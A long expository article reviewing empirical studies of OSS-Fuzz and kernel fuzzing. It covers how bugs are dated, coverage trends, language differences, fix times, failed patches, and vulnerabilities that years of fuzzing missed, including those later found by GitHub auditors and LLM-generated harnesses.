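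Keller and colleagues dated bugs differently and looked at each project separately. For each fix, they searched the project's version history for the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and treated that change as the bug's origin. This method can mistake a harmless later edit for the cause, and it worked for only 8,114 bugs, about a quarter of the reports for which OSS-Fuzz had recorded a fix. Of those 8,114 bugs, 3,813 (47%) were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

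They then fitted a straight line to the number of reports per day in each of 562 projects, and it sloped downward in 532 of them (94.6%). For example, systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, had 58 reports in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. But when they removed the bugs that predated fuzzing, only 278 of 536 projects (51.9%) still had a downward slope, barely more than the half expected by chance.

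So the decline in reports comes mostly from projects running out of old bugs that their fuzzers can reach. That is a real improvement, and probably a lasting one for those bugs. But the rate of new bugs has not generally fallen. Keller and colleagues had suggested that developers might learn from fuzzing reports and make fewer such mistakes. These counts give little support to that idea, but they don't rule it out, because the projects were growing and the counts do not adjust for size. If a codebase doubled and its number of new bugs stayed constant, that would mean its developers had become more careful.

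Kato and colleagues dated bugs more precisely, but for a much smaller group. They took vulnerabilities for which a public database names the exact change that introduced them, and chose the 15 C and C++ projects with at least ten days on which developers had introduced one. On 347 (2.28%) of the 15,210 days with code changes and a coverage report, developers introduced at least one vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz later found. OSS-Fuzz found 16.1% of the 968 vulnerabilities on the day they were introduced and the rest on a later day, so even a fuzzer that finds only new bugs always has a backlog. The 2.28% is not a reliable estimate for OSS-Fuzz as a whole, because the selection favors projects with many vulnerabilities and a day counts as clean if OSS-Fuzz has not yet found the vulnerabilities introduced on it.

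Even perfect dates would not quite settle the matter. An old bug can turn up late because it is hard to trigger, or because somebody has only just written a harness that reaches it. Bugs are found in bursts, and new harnesses cause some of those bursts. Researchers would also need to know when each faulty line first ran under the fuzzer. Projects whose code has almost stopped changing would be a simpler test, since anything the fuzzer still finds there must be old.

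### Coverage and the number of sessions

If fuzzers were steadily reaching more of the old code, coverage should rise over successive sessions, and at first sight it does. Shirai and colleagues took the median line coverage of all projects at each session number and found that its Spearman rank correlation with session number was 0.962, where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means there is no consistent direction. Coverage rose fastest over the first 200 sessions and then more slowly, roughly in a straight line.

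Within individual projects, the correlation between sessions and coverage ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a median of 0.006. In the typical project, then, more sessions did not mean more coverage.

Part of the explanation is that coverage is the percentage of a program's lines that the fuzzer runs, and programs keep growing. The encryption library mbedtls is the clearest case, with a correlation of −0.99 over 2,247 coverage reports. The fuzzer ran nearly the same number of lines throughout, while developers kept adding code that it did not run. If a fuzzer runs 30,000 lines of a 40,000-line program, coverage is 75%. If the program grows to 60,000 lines and the fuzzer still runs 30,000, coverage falls to 50%.

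That accounts for projects whose coverage fell, but not for the rise in the pooled figure. The mix of projects probably contributes to the rise, since the median at session 2,000 includes only projects that have been enrolled for years. For example, three projects with constant coverage could produce a rising median. Suppose one has 20% coverage and joined a year ago, another has 40% and joined three years ago, and the third has 60% and joined six years ago. The median would be 40% at session 300, 50% at session 1,000, when only two projects remain, and 60% at session 2,000, when only one does. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a rise of half a percentage point over six years can score as high as a rise of fifty. Following the same projects throughout would show how much of the increase comes from projects improving their coverage.

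The study's figures on coverage changes are more useful for working out where late bugs come from. Shirai and colleagues compared coverage before and after sessions that found a bug and sessions that didn't. Coverage rose in 51.6% of the sessions that found a bug and 20.6% of the others, fell in 27.9% and 18.4%, and stayed the same in 20.5% and 61.0%. If we apply these shares to the 2.19% detection rate, a session has roughly a 5% chance of finding a bug when coverage rises, 3% when it falls, and under 1% when it doesn't change.

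Coverage most likely falls because developers have added a lot of code the fuzzer does not yet reach, which is also how Shirai and colleagues interpret it. Bugs found on days when coverage falls fit the idea that late finds come from new code. Rises are ambiguous, since coverage goes up both when the fuzzer runs new code and when it reaches an old function for the first time. The comparison also uses only 5,465 reports, about 11% of the total, because Shirai and colleagues required the build and the coverage report to come from exactly the same version of the project.

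### Differences between programming languages

Shirai and colleagues (2026) sorted 61,444 bugs from 559 projects by each project's main language. They calculated the number of bugs per build for each project, using 999,248 builds in total, and took the median for each language. They also measured patch coverage, the share of newly changed lines that the fuzzer runs, and the time from the build in which a bug first appeared to its report.

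| Language | Projects | Bugs | Bugs per build (median) | Patch coverage (median) | Days to detection (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78 | 5,364 | about 0.02 | under 10% | 7.0 |
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | 0.025 | under 10% | 9.5 |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | about 0.02 | 30.2% | not measured |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | about 0.02 | under 10% | 2.8 |
| Python | 41 | 769 | 0.014 | 22.9% | 26.8 |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | 0.025 | under 10% | 3.9 |

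C++ projects account for 77% of the bugs, so any statement about "OSS-Fuzz bugs" is largely about C++. A few projects also account for much of the total. The average across all builds is 0.06 bugs per build, about three times the typical median.

Fuzzers detect bugs at similar rates across languages. Only Python differed significantly from any other language, and only from C++ and Java. The bugs they find differ much more. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, yet fuzzers find bugs in Rust projects about as often as in C++ ones. However, OSS-Fuzz classes fewer than 10% of the Rust bugs as vulnerabilities, compared with about 23% for all languages together. Java has the highest share, 46.3%, but almost all of its vulnerabilities are of medium severity, while in the other languages most are high or critical.

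The patch coverage column matters most for judging whether fuzzing has hardened software. In the typical C or C++ project, the fuzzer runs fewer than one in ten of the lines that developers have just changed. The small but steady number of bugs it finds in new code therefore come only from the parts that harnesses already reach, and nobody knows how many bugs developers add in the rest.

The short detection times cover only bugs that ClusterFuzz could date, because the researchers had to exclude reports with no record of when the failure began. This removes many of the oldest bugs. Keller and colleagues used version history and found a far longer median lifespan of 324 days. Most of the difference probably comes from which bugs each method can date.

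Shirai and colleagues caution that language may not be the cause of these differences. Python projects, for example, have good patch coverage but slow detection, and they do not determine why. The Python projects are also much smaller than the C++ ones, with a median of about 26,000 lines compared with 126,000.

### Which projects and bugs the studies count

All these figures describe projects that joined OSS-Fuzz and stayed. The service accepts only open-source software and concentrates on widely used projects. Shirai and colleagues note that such projects tend to have careful code review, and that some developers run fuzzers on their own machines before submitting a change, so the bugs they catch never reach the tracker. A neglected library might have a much larger burst of bugs when it joined, and its maintainers might never fix them all.

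Requiring 365 coverage measurements excluded 410 of the 1,288 projects that OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed by January 2025. Some were new, but others may have left or stopped compiling, and those are the projects where continuous fuzzing most plainly failed. The rate at session 2,000 is based on little more than a hundred projects that joined early. If their bug rate differs from that of later projects, the overall rate could look flat while rising or falling in both groups.

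The 2026 study includes only projects with at least ten bugs, which leaves 563 of 1,311. This minimum is sensible for comparing languages, but it keeps the medians from being near zero and would remove any project that has really run out of findable bugs. In the 2025 study, the 49,470 fixed reports come from 808 projects, and another 70 projects had at least a year of fuzzing without a single fixed bug. The figures don't show whether those 70 have clean code or poor harnesses.

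The 2025 study also dropped 16,487 reports, 23% of the total, because their status was something other than "Fixed". A session whose only report is still open therefore counts as having found nothing. If the dropped reports were all real bugs, spread evenly over time, the long-run rate would be nearer 2.8% than 2.19%. They are probably more common among recent bugs, which developers have had less time to fix, and this could account for some of the slight downward drift. Many of them may not be real bugs, however. When the researchers also kept reports that developers had closed as "Won't fix", in the 2026 study, they dropped only 7% of reports.

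Keller and colleagues explain that OSS-Fuzz also marks a bug "Fixed" if the saved input stops failing because developers deleted the feature or changed the code for some reason other than repairing the bug.

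## How fast bugs are fixed and how often new ones appear

A bug that a fuzzer finds within days of its introduction and a developer fixes within a week may never reach users, while one that goes unnoticed for a year has probably shipped in several releases. Bug counts don't distinguish between these cases, so researchers have also measured how long each bug lasted. The two main studies of OSS-Fuzz seem to disagree badly, with bugs lasting about ten days in one and most of a year in the other.

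### Ten days from introduction to fix

Ding and Le Goues used dates from the OSS-Fuzz tracker for 23,907 bugs in 316 projects up to October 2020. The median time was 5 days from introduction to detection and 5.3 days from detection to fix. They counted a bug as introduced at the end of the window in which ClusterFuzz placed the first failure, detected when ClusterFuzz filed the report, and fixed when ClusterFuzz confirmed that the saved input no longer caused a failure.

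Developers fixed 18,759 of the bugs, and 90% of those fixes met the 90-day disclosure deadline. Of all 23,907 reports, including the unfixed ones, 71% met the deadline. The second figure slightly understates how well developers did, because some of the unfixed reports probably don't describe a fault in the software.

Many of those doubtful reports concern flaky bugs, which the saved input triggers only on some runs. ClusterFuzz reports such a failure only if it keeps recurring, yet flaky bugs still made up 13% of the total. A developer who can't reproduce a crash has little evidence to work from and may suspect that the test machine was overloaded.

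| Kind of bug | Median days to detect | Median days to fix | Share unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5.3 | 22% |
| Flaky | 34 | 43 | 86% |
| Reproducible | 4 | 5.1 | 12% |
| Reproducible timeouts | 32 | 10 | 21% |

Timeouts, where the program runs for too long on some input, were the most common type of bug. Out-of-memory bugs came third, and developers left 21% of the reproducible ones unfixed. Both types are hard for a fuzzer to find because coverage usually doesn't record how many times a loop has run, so an input that makes the program work harder doesn't count as progress. They are also tedious to reproduce and less dangerous than memory corruption, such as writes past the end of a buffer, which developers fixed in a median of 2.8 days.

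Developers don't always fix bugs in order of severity, though. About 11% of the bugs that ClusterFuzz checked were "fuzz blockers", which crash the program so often that the fuzzer rarely gets to the code behind them. ClusterFuzz found these in a median of 0.6 days, but developers took 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 for other bugs. While a blocker stays open, new bugs in the code behind it can go undetected. Some blockers are also dangerous in themselves, including 213 reads past the end of a buffer, which an attacker with a fuzzer could probably find just as quickly.

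The medians are also a poor guide to workload, because bugs don't arrive evenly. In many projects with more than 200 bugs, Ding and Le Goues saw long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts. ClusterFuzz makes the bursts steeper by giving more machines to harnesses that are reaching new code. Ding and Le Goues warned that many unexpected reports can overwhelm developers and make them defensive. AI-generated reports have since caused the same problem on a larger scale.

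### Why another study found 324 days

Keller and colleagues studied OSS-Fuzz reports up to March 2022 and found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days by the time a developer fixed it. About 41% of bugs had lasted more than a year. Once OSS-Fuzz detected a bug, however, the median time to a fix was 2 days, and developers responded to three quarters of bugs within a week.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the two studies date the same events. Suppose a developer writes a faulty line in January 2015, and a maintainer adds a harness for that code on March 1, 2018. The fuzzer finds the bug on March 6, a developer commits a fix on March 8, and ClusterFuzz confirms it on March 10. Builds from before March 1 have no harness to run the input, so ClusterFuzz can't trace the failure to an earlier date. By Ding and Le Goues's method, detection took 5 days and the fix took 4. Keller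 and colleagues searched the version history for the change that last touched the repaired lines. By their method, the bug was more than three years old when the fuzzer found it, and the developer fixed it in 2 days.

Both descriptions of this bug are correct. The first measures how quickly fuzzing works once it can trigger a failure, and the second measures how long the mistake was in the code, and therefore how long users were exposed. Nearly half of the bugs that Keller and colleagues dated were older than their project's first OSS-Fuzz report, so the 324 days partly measure how late projects started fuzzing.

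Version history can make a bug look older or newer than it is. For example, a function may copy data safely as long as its callers check the length first. Years later, someone adds a caller that skips the check, and the fix puts the check inside the old function. The history then dates the bug to the old lines, although the program became vulnerable only with the new caller. ClusterFuzz would date this bug correctly. If a developer reformats a faulty line, an old bug can look new.

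*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) used a similar method on more than 3,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Li and Paxson checked 25 fixes by hand, and all but one had changed code that was insecure to begin with. But when the history gave an age of under ten days, they found that the vulnerability was older. They also had to ignore the 23% of commits that only added lines, since there was no earlier version of those lines whose age they could measure.

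The vulnerabilities Li and Paxson studied had a median lifespan of 438 days, taking the median for each project and then the median of those. The comparable figure from Keller and colleagues is 303.5 days, which they took as evidence that OSS-Fuzz shortens the life of bugs. The comparison understates the benefit in one respect, because fuzzers are especially good at finding buffer overflows, which had a median lifespan of 781 days in Li and Paxson's data. But the two groups of bugs also differ in other ways, since many of Li and Paxson's vulnerabilities came from web software and many fuzzing bugs have no security impact. A fairer test would compare similar bugs that the same projects introduced before and after they began fuzzing.

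Quick reports should also help developers learn from their mistakes, but only if the person who made the mistake sees the report. Keller and colleagues found that the same developer introduced and fixed the bug in about 46% of cases. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because they matched people by email address and counted anyone who used two addresses as two people. A low share is to be expected for old bugs, whose authors may have left. In systemd, which the team examined closely, a small group of contributors wrote most of the fixes.

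### Regressions and old bugs

Zhu and Böhme found that about 77% of OSS-Fuzz bugs were regressions, a figure that depends on tracing each bug to the change that introduced it. Kato and colleagues describe how ClusterFuzz narrows down that change by binary search. It takes a version that crashes on the saved input and an older one that doesn't, then tests the version halfway between them. If that version crashes, the bug was introduced earlier; otherwise, it was introduced later. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests can search a thousand versions.

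Keller and colleagues' figures imply a lower share, since only 53% of the bugs in their sample were newer than the project's first report. Part of the gap comes from cases like the new caller, which a binary search dates to the recent change and version history dates to the old function. The samples also differ, because Keller and colleagues could date only about a quarter of the bugs with a recorded fix. In a separate study of the Linux kernel, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that about three quarters of the new bugs detected in 2021 and 2022 came from patches less than a year old.

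A high share of regressions means that fuzzing is catching recent mistakes, but it is almost no help in estimating how many old bugs remain. If a fuzzer finds 18 recently introduced bugs and 2 old ones in a year, 90% are regressions, whether the code still contains ten old bugs that the fuzzer can't trigger or a thousand. After several years of fuzzing, nearly all the bugs it finds will be recent in either case, because the old bugs it could find easily are gone.

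How well quick fixes protect users depends on how often a project releases. Take a bug that is fixed ten days after it is introduced, in line with the medians from Ding and Le Goues. If the project releases every eight weeks and developers are equally likely to add the bug on any day, it ships only if they add it in the last ten days before a release, about 18% of the time. With a release every two weeks, the bug ships 71% of the time, although the next release usually removes it. Anyone who runs the development version gets the bug immediately.

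Even so, the 5-day median understates how long it takes to detect bugs in new code as a whole, because it includes only bugs the fuzzer has found. A bug that a developer added in 2018 and the fuzzer found in 2025 would be missing from any study that ended in 2020.

Several groups have tried to speed up detection by concentrating on recent changes. Zhu and Böhme built a fuzzer that spends more effort on code that developers changed recently or often. Lee and colleagues did something similar for the kernel, and Kato and colleagues report that this version improved the time to expose bugs by 61% over ordinary syzkaller. Kato's group used a model to predict which days' changes were most likely to contain a vulnerability, and simulated extra fuzzing on those days. The best strategy needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability found, against 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions.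 All three approaches protect new code better, but they leave less computing time for old code unless the project pays for more machines.

### Fixes that fail

An incomplete fix leaves part of the original fault in place, so the vulnerability remains even though the project has announced a repair. A fix can also cause a regression by breaking something that worked.

Li and Paxson looked for failed repairs by searching each project's history for later commits that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. They found more than one commit for 682 vulnerabilities, 22% of the total. In 242 of these cases, developers had made all the commits within 24 hours, which suggested that they had split one repair into pieces. The researchers read a random sample of 50 of the remaining 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, including four where it did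 both. In the other 11, the later commits were harmless, such as added tests or documentation.

Scaled up to all the vulnerabilities, this gives about 7% with incomplete fixes and 5% with fixes that caused new faults. With a sample of only 50, chance alone could put the first figure anywhere from about 5% to 9%. The real rate is probably higher, because the search missed any follow-up that didn't mention the earlier fix, and the newest fixes had little time to fail. *SoK: From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar minimum for the kernel, where at least 4.1% of fixes for syzbot's bugs repaired another fix in the same collection.

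The median time to correct a failed fix was about half a year if the fix was incomplete and 33 days if it caused a new error. New errors tend to disrupt users, who complain, while an incomplete fix may have no visible effect until someone looks for the remaining bug. Incomplete fixes also help attackers, because the first patch shows them exactly where to look.

Both OSS-Fuzz studies would miss most of these failures, because ClusterFuzz checks only the saved input. If a similar input still causes a failure, the fuzzer may later report it as a separate bug. If 7% of fixes needed another six months, the median time to fix would hardly change, but the average would rise by about 13 days.

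### From the repository to the user

Users are safe from a bug only once they install a version that contains the fix. For much open-source software, that means waiting for the project to release it and then for a Linux distribution to package it. Some programs also carry their own copy of a library, and somebody has to update each copy.

Li and Paxson measured the first part of this delay by comparing the date of each fix with the date of the earliest public disclosure they could find. Almost 70% of fixes were in the public repository before the vulnerability was announced, and more than half had been there for over a week. Anyone following the repository could have studied the change and attacked systems that didn't yet have it. For 21% of vulnerabilities, disclosure came before the fix, and a quarter of those were still unpatched 30 days later.

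Those figures stop at disclosure, so they leave out the time that distributions take to issue an update, that other developers take to replace an embedded copy, and that users take to install the fixed version. Some distributors get advance warning. *Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (2023) describes a shared mailing list on which Fedora and others handle security issues. The list helps only when somebody recognises a bug as a security issue and reports it there.

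Ding and Le Goues found CVE entries for only 98 of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs. Even among writes past the end of a buffer, the type most likely to let an attacker run code, just 40 of 438 had one. The true numbers may be slightly higher, because the researchers could match a CVE entry to a bug only if the entry linked to the OSS-Fuzz report. Security scanners that rely on CVEs would therefore have missed nearly all of these bugs. Without a CVE, a distributor could easily have mistaken a fix for a routine correction and left it out of an older version it still supported.

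OSS-Fuzz now also sends its security bugs to OSV, a public vulnerability database, which partly closes this gap for tools that read the database. But publication increases the risk for anyone who is slow to update. Ding and Le Goues collected public reports that link to the input that triggered each bug, so anyone could try that input on an old copy of the software.

Older versions also need their own repairs, since the surrounding code may have changed. Bai and colleagues describe a three-line kernel fix that developers had to port to seven stable versions. They found another 2,329 fixes in discussions about moving patches to stable versions, with a median of four versions per fix. One automated tool they cite correctly adapted 75% of 350 patches to an older kernel.

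Some vulnerabilities need several patches, and a distributor that takes the first but misses the second has software that looks repaired but remains vulnerable. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) studies such vulnerabilities and reports that analysing and applying their patches is still challenging. Woo (2025) warns that an unreliable published patch can give the same false assurance.

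### Whether fixes have become faster

There is no good evidence on whether OSS-Fuzz bugs are being fixed faster or more slowly over time. Ding and Le Goues reported a fix time of 5.3 days in 2021, and Keller and colleagues reported 2 days in 2023, but the figures are not directly comparable. The first study timed bugs until ClusterFuzz confirmed the fix, and the second only until a developer committed it. Some of Keller's response times were negative because a developer had already fixed the bug on another branch before OSS-Fuzz reported it. Neither study gives fix times by year.

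Bai and colleagues measured the time from first crash to fix, by year, for 6,946 kernel bugs that syzbot lists as fixed. The median was 471 days in 2017 and 291 in 2018, when syzbot was new and working through a backlog of old bugs. In 2019 it fell to about three weeks, and it stayed between 15 and 25 days for six years. The medians for the latest years are slightly too low because slow bugs from those years are still open and so not yet in the data.

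Bai and colleagues conclude that better bug finding has not led to faster repair. That is fair, although a flat median doesn't necessarily mean developers have made no progress. If more reports come in each year and the typical one still takes three weeks to fix, developers are fixing more bugs. The median also covers only fixed bugs, so it could stay flat while a growing number of reports went unanswered.

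Part of the delay is time spent waiting. For the 3,371 bugs whose full timeline the researchers could reconstruct, an average of 51% of the time passed before anyone posted a patch. Revising the patch took 4%, and review and acceptance took 11%. Another 35% passed between the fix entering the kernel and syzbot confirming that the bug was gone. Better patch-writing tools could shorten the time before a patch is posted, but only if someone is available to look at the report and start work.

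The one clear report of faster repair comes from Google. *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* (Abreu, Ravanbakhsh and Viswanathan, 2021) describes how the company automated the search for the commit that introduced each crash in its own C and C++ libraries, and reports that critical fuzzer bugs then stayed open for less time. Before that, developers got a crashing input and instructions for reproducing the failure, and had to find the responsible change themselves. Google can also assign an employee to each bug, which a volunteer project often can't do.

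## What fuzzing missed in projects it had tested for years

Studies of the OSS-Fuzz tracker count only the bugs that fuzzers found, so learning what fuzzers missed requires searching the same code in another way. Since 2024, several researchers have done this in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. They found serious vulnerabilities, at least two of which had probably been in the code for twenty years or more.

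### What GitHub's auditors found

GStreamer is the multimedia library of the GNOME desktop. On Ubuntu, it runs when a user plays a video, and the file browser uses it to make thumbnails when a user opens a folder of media files. GStreamer had been continuously fuzzed for seven years when Antonio Morales of GitHub Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists eight buffer overflows or other out-of-bounds writes, and one vulnerability that let an input overwrite a function pointer. Most of the rest were out-of-bounds reads and crashes.

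OSS-Fuzz missed these bugs mainly because it ran so little of GStreamer's code. The project had two harnesses, which covered about 19% of the code, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and coverage of the compression library bzip2 was 93%.

The file formats also made fuzzing difficult. An MP4 file consists of nested boxes, each of which begins with its own size. Suppose a fuzzer inserts 4 bytes into a 100-byte box inside a 500-byte box. The size fields still give 100 and 500, so the program misreads what follows. To keep the file valid, the fuzzer would have to correct the size of that box and every box around it, which ordinary mutation doesn't do. Morales wrote a generator that builds a random tree of boxes, labels them, fills them with a few bytes of data and calculates the sizes last. He started the fuzzer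 with about four million of these small files, and GitHub credits the method with some of the most interesting finds in the MP4 and MKV code.

The next GStreamer release contained more than 40 security fixes, according to release notes quoted by Coopersmith (2025), so the repairs went beyond the 29 reported flaws. Another release in April 2026 fixed a heap buffer overflow in the code that reads MKV files, where the audit had already found several bugs, according to a security mailing list post by Solar Designer (2026). It isn't clear whether the overflow predates the audit.

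Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu, looked much better protected, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Kevin Backhouse, Morales's colleague, published an attack on Ubuntu's document viewer, Evince, that runs the attacker's code when the victim opens a malicious file. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, a separate library for DjVu, an old format for scanned documents. Evince ships with DjVuLibre by default, but Poppler's OSS-Fuzz build doesn't include it, so even 100% coverage of Poppler would not have exposed the bug. Libraries that Poppler itself uses, such as FreeType, apparently run without the instrumentation that records coverage, so the fuzzer can't detect when an input reaches new code in them.

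Exiv2 reads and edits the metadata in image files. Backhouse helped to enroll it in OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and fuzzing then uncovered several vulnerabilities. More than three years later, other researchers were still reporting new ones, including CVE-2025-26623 and CVE-2025-54080. GitHub blames the choice of what to fuzz, though it gives no coverage figure for Exiv2. People who test media libraries concentrate on decoding, because it is the most obvious target for a malicious file, and neglect the code that writes files. But a server that converts uploaded images also runs the writing code. GitHub doesn't say when developers introduced these two bugs, so they could be newer than the enrollment.

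Morales adds that enrollment itself can do harm, because many developers treat it as a formality and assume that Google now protects their project, even if the OSS-Fuzz build is failing and no fuzzing is happening.

### Coverage that drops unnoticed

Poor harnesses may have been poor from the start or become worse as the software changed. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, tested the second possibility on 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, using data from October 2016 to October 2024. They identified 9,609 harness versions, each lasting from one update of a project's harnesses to the next, and measured how coverage changed within each version.

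Average coverage hardly changed, declining slightly over the first 36 weeks, and many harnesses kept their coverage for years without any maintenance. This fits the flat coverage that Shirai and colleagues found in the typical project. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share grew with time.

The average also leaves out the worst failures, because Görz and colleagues excluded harnesses that no longer built. Across the 342 projects, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. They cite an earlier study by Nourry and colleagues, which found that 5% of builds failed in the median project and that developers fixed 80% of failures within a day. So the missing days probably come mostly from a minority of projects that stayed broken for a long time.

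A falling coverage figure doesn't always mean less testing. Görz and colleagues sorted by cause 257 lasting drops of at least five points and 65 related cases.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Coverage run failed partway, or the fuzzer had very few saved inputs | 158 |
| Changes to the project's code or its harnesses | 71 |
| Report began to include outside libraries | 47 |
| Some harnesses stopped building | 27 |
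| Sporadic errors, deliberate removals and unclear cases | 19 |

Some of these drops were harmless. One project of 255 lines lost 93% of its coverage overnight because its report began to count 42,000 lines of third-party code. In 23 of the 71 drops that involved code changes, the compiler had merely stopped leaving out unused functions, which raised the total line count. In 29 others, developers had added features that the harnesses didn't reach. In 12, someone had made a mistake while updating the harness.

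The large group at the top of the table is harder to judge. When a coverage measurement ran out of memory or time, OSS-Fuzz ignored the error and recorded a success. One harness for sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux, fell from about 12,000 saved inputs to 21 in early 2023. Görz and colleagues warn that fuzzing with so few saved inputs is probably ineffective, even if coverage looks respectable.

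Curl lost much of its fuzzing coverage for about a year, from the end of 2022 until early 2024. OpenSSL had stopped compiling in curl's OSS-Fuzz setup, and the harnesses that depended on it disappeared. Other harnesses still compiled, so OSS-Fuzz treated the build as successful and filed no report. A security review in 2024 revealed that curl's developers had "accidentally drastically shrunk the fuzzing coverage a while back without even noticing". A lack of fuzzing reports in 2023 was therefore not a reliable sign of cleaner code.

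Görz and colleagues also compared the week before and the week after more than 6,000 harness updates. Coverage barely changed, but the number of bugs found per changed line of code rose significantly, with a burst in the first few days. New harness code seems to exercise the same functions in new ways, which triggers bugs that long fuzzing through the old harness had missed. Part of the burst comes from changes that developers often make to the program at the same time. After the burst, the rate stayed stable even when nobody updated the harness again.

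Projects that updated their harnesses more often per changed line of code also found more bugs per changed line, with a rank correlation of 0.65. That figure probably overstates the link, because a project whose code rarely changes can score high on both measures.

After the study, the researchers added warnings to Fuzz Introspector, a tool that analyses OSS-Fuzz projects. Its overview page now shows when a harness has vanished or when coverage has fallen more than 5% below its best value in the past 30 days. Maintainers still have to visit the page to see them. At the end of July 2025, the tool could analyse 1,957 harnesses, and 1,665 of them (85%) were below 30% coverage, the level at which it classifies a harness as blocked. The tool uses static analysis to work out what a harness could reach, which can include code that no input would ever run. Another harness may also cover what one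 misses, but narrow harnesses are still clearly the norm.

### Code that no input can reach

*Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) examines why coverage stops growing by studying the conditions in the code that fuzzers never got past. It calls these conditions "fuzz blockers", a term also used for crashes that keep recurring.

Their main example comes from LibPNG, the standard library for PNG images. After more than six years of fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz, one check still gave the same answer for every saved input, so the function behind it never ran. The function handles data that isn't part of the basic PNG format, and LibPNG uses it only if the calling program turns this feature on, which LibPNG's single harness never did. No image file could have reached the function through that harness, but a new harness reached it. A harness for iGraph, a library for analysing networks,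 tested one algorithm only on graphs whose links have a direction, so the code for undirected graphs never ran.

Of 34 blockers in the two libraries, 21 did not depend on the input, including all 12 in LibPNG. This is the source of an often-repeated figure, which Shirai and colleagues restate as 61.7% of blockers being due to harness design. But the study was preliminary and covered only two libraries, one of which had a single harness, and the researchers had deliberately avoided libraries with high coverage. Two of the 21 blockers also guard error-handling code that no harness could reach. The study is too limited to generalize the figure to OSS-Fuzz as a whole, but the figure is consistent with the GStreamer audit and the failures that Görz and colleagues examined.

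Some of the study's results also favor the fuzzers. Only three of the 34 blockers clearly depended on the input, and all three needed a graph with an extreme number of points or links. None was a "magic number", a fixed value that a file must contain and that used to stop fuzzers regularly.

### Bugs in code that fuzzers already run

Coverage shows that a line ran, but a buggy line can run thousands of times without failing. In an example from GitHub, a web server function divides by a number calculated from the length of the padding in a request, and that number is zero only if the padding is exactly 4,312 bytes long. The fuzzer covered the whole function and ran it 1,910 times without finding the bug. If the fuzzer chose the padding length at random from all 32-bit numbers, 1,910 tries would have about a one in two million chance of picking 4,312.

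Morales's remedy is a tool that counts a variable's values as coverage. It divides the possible values into ranges, and the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach a new range. Narrower ranges around suspicious values bring the fuzzer closer to the bug. Doing this for every variable would produce far too many new "paths", so an experienced person has to choose which variables to track.

Some bugs appear only when code runs in a particular order. Suppose a program runs several plugins that all modify the same data. Once a fuzzer has run each plugin, running them in a new order doesn't count as new coverage, even if only that order causes a failure. Some fuzzers can also record which code ran just before each piece of code, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Morales aims for over 90% ordinary coverage and regards 60% as very good for this stricter kind.

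Other bugs need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. CVE-2022-40303, in the XML library libxml2, requires an input larger than 2 GB, while the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about 1 MB. Backhouse found a flaw in Poppler that occurs only when a counter wraps around to zero after about four billion increments. His demonstration took 12 hours. Fuzzers typically run each input for 1 to 10 milliseconds, because they depend on trying hundreds or thousands of inputs a second. A 12-hour attack isn't realistic, but one that takes a few seconds is, and a fuzzer would miss it just as easily.

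Once triggered, all these bugs eventually produce an error that a sanitizer can detect. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own unwritten rules, usually don't. Curl's TFTP flaw was a logic bug, and even full coverage of both code and values would not have exposed it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using LLMs to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

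### Harnesses written by language models

If missing harnesses are the biggest gap, software that writes harnesses should expose many old bugs. Google began to test this in August 2023. An LLM drafts a harness, corrects it until it compiles, then runs it briefly and fixes obvious mistakes. It then fuzzes for longer and separates crashes caused by real bugs from those caused by errors in the harness. Google also gives the model information about the project, such as function definitions and existing tests, so that it guesses less.

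Google (2024) reported that by November 2024 these harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses had also found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

The most striking miss was CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, which GitHub uses as its example of thorough fuzzing. Google believes the bug had been there for about 20 years and that none of the existing human-written harnesses could have found it. The flaw lets a program write outside a buffer, which can crash the program or allow an attacker to run code, though The Hacker News (2024) gives it a severity score of 4.3 out of 10. Google reported the bug on September 16, and OpenSSL published a fix on October 16.

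A less serious vulnerability, in the data-format library cJSON, is harder to explain by a lack of coverage, because a human-written harness already tested the faulty function. A generated harness for the same function found the vulnerability that the human one had missed. Google points out that the same lines can behave differently under different settings.

Google's own total has grown little, at least on the project's page, which lists 30 bugs. The newest large results come from a team called FuzzingBrain, which by spring 2026 had reported 103 vulnerabilities in 56 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 70 of the vulnerabilities. The team first audited 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses for mistakes, such as calling a library's functions in the wrong order, and submitted 53 repairs. Correcting the harnesses also exposed two bugs in the libraries, including a low-severity out-of-bounds read that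 had been in OpenSSL's code for the DES cipher for 25 years. OpenSSL's maintainers have fixed it.

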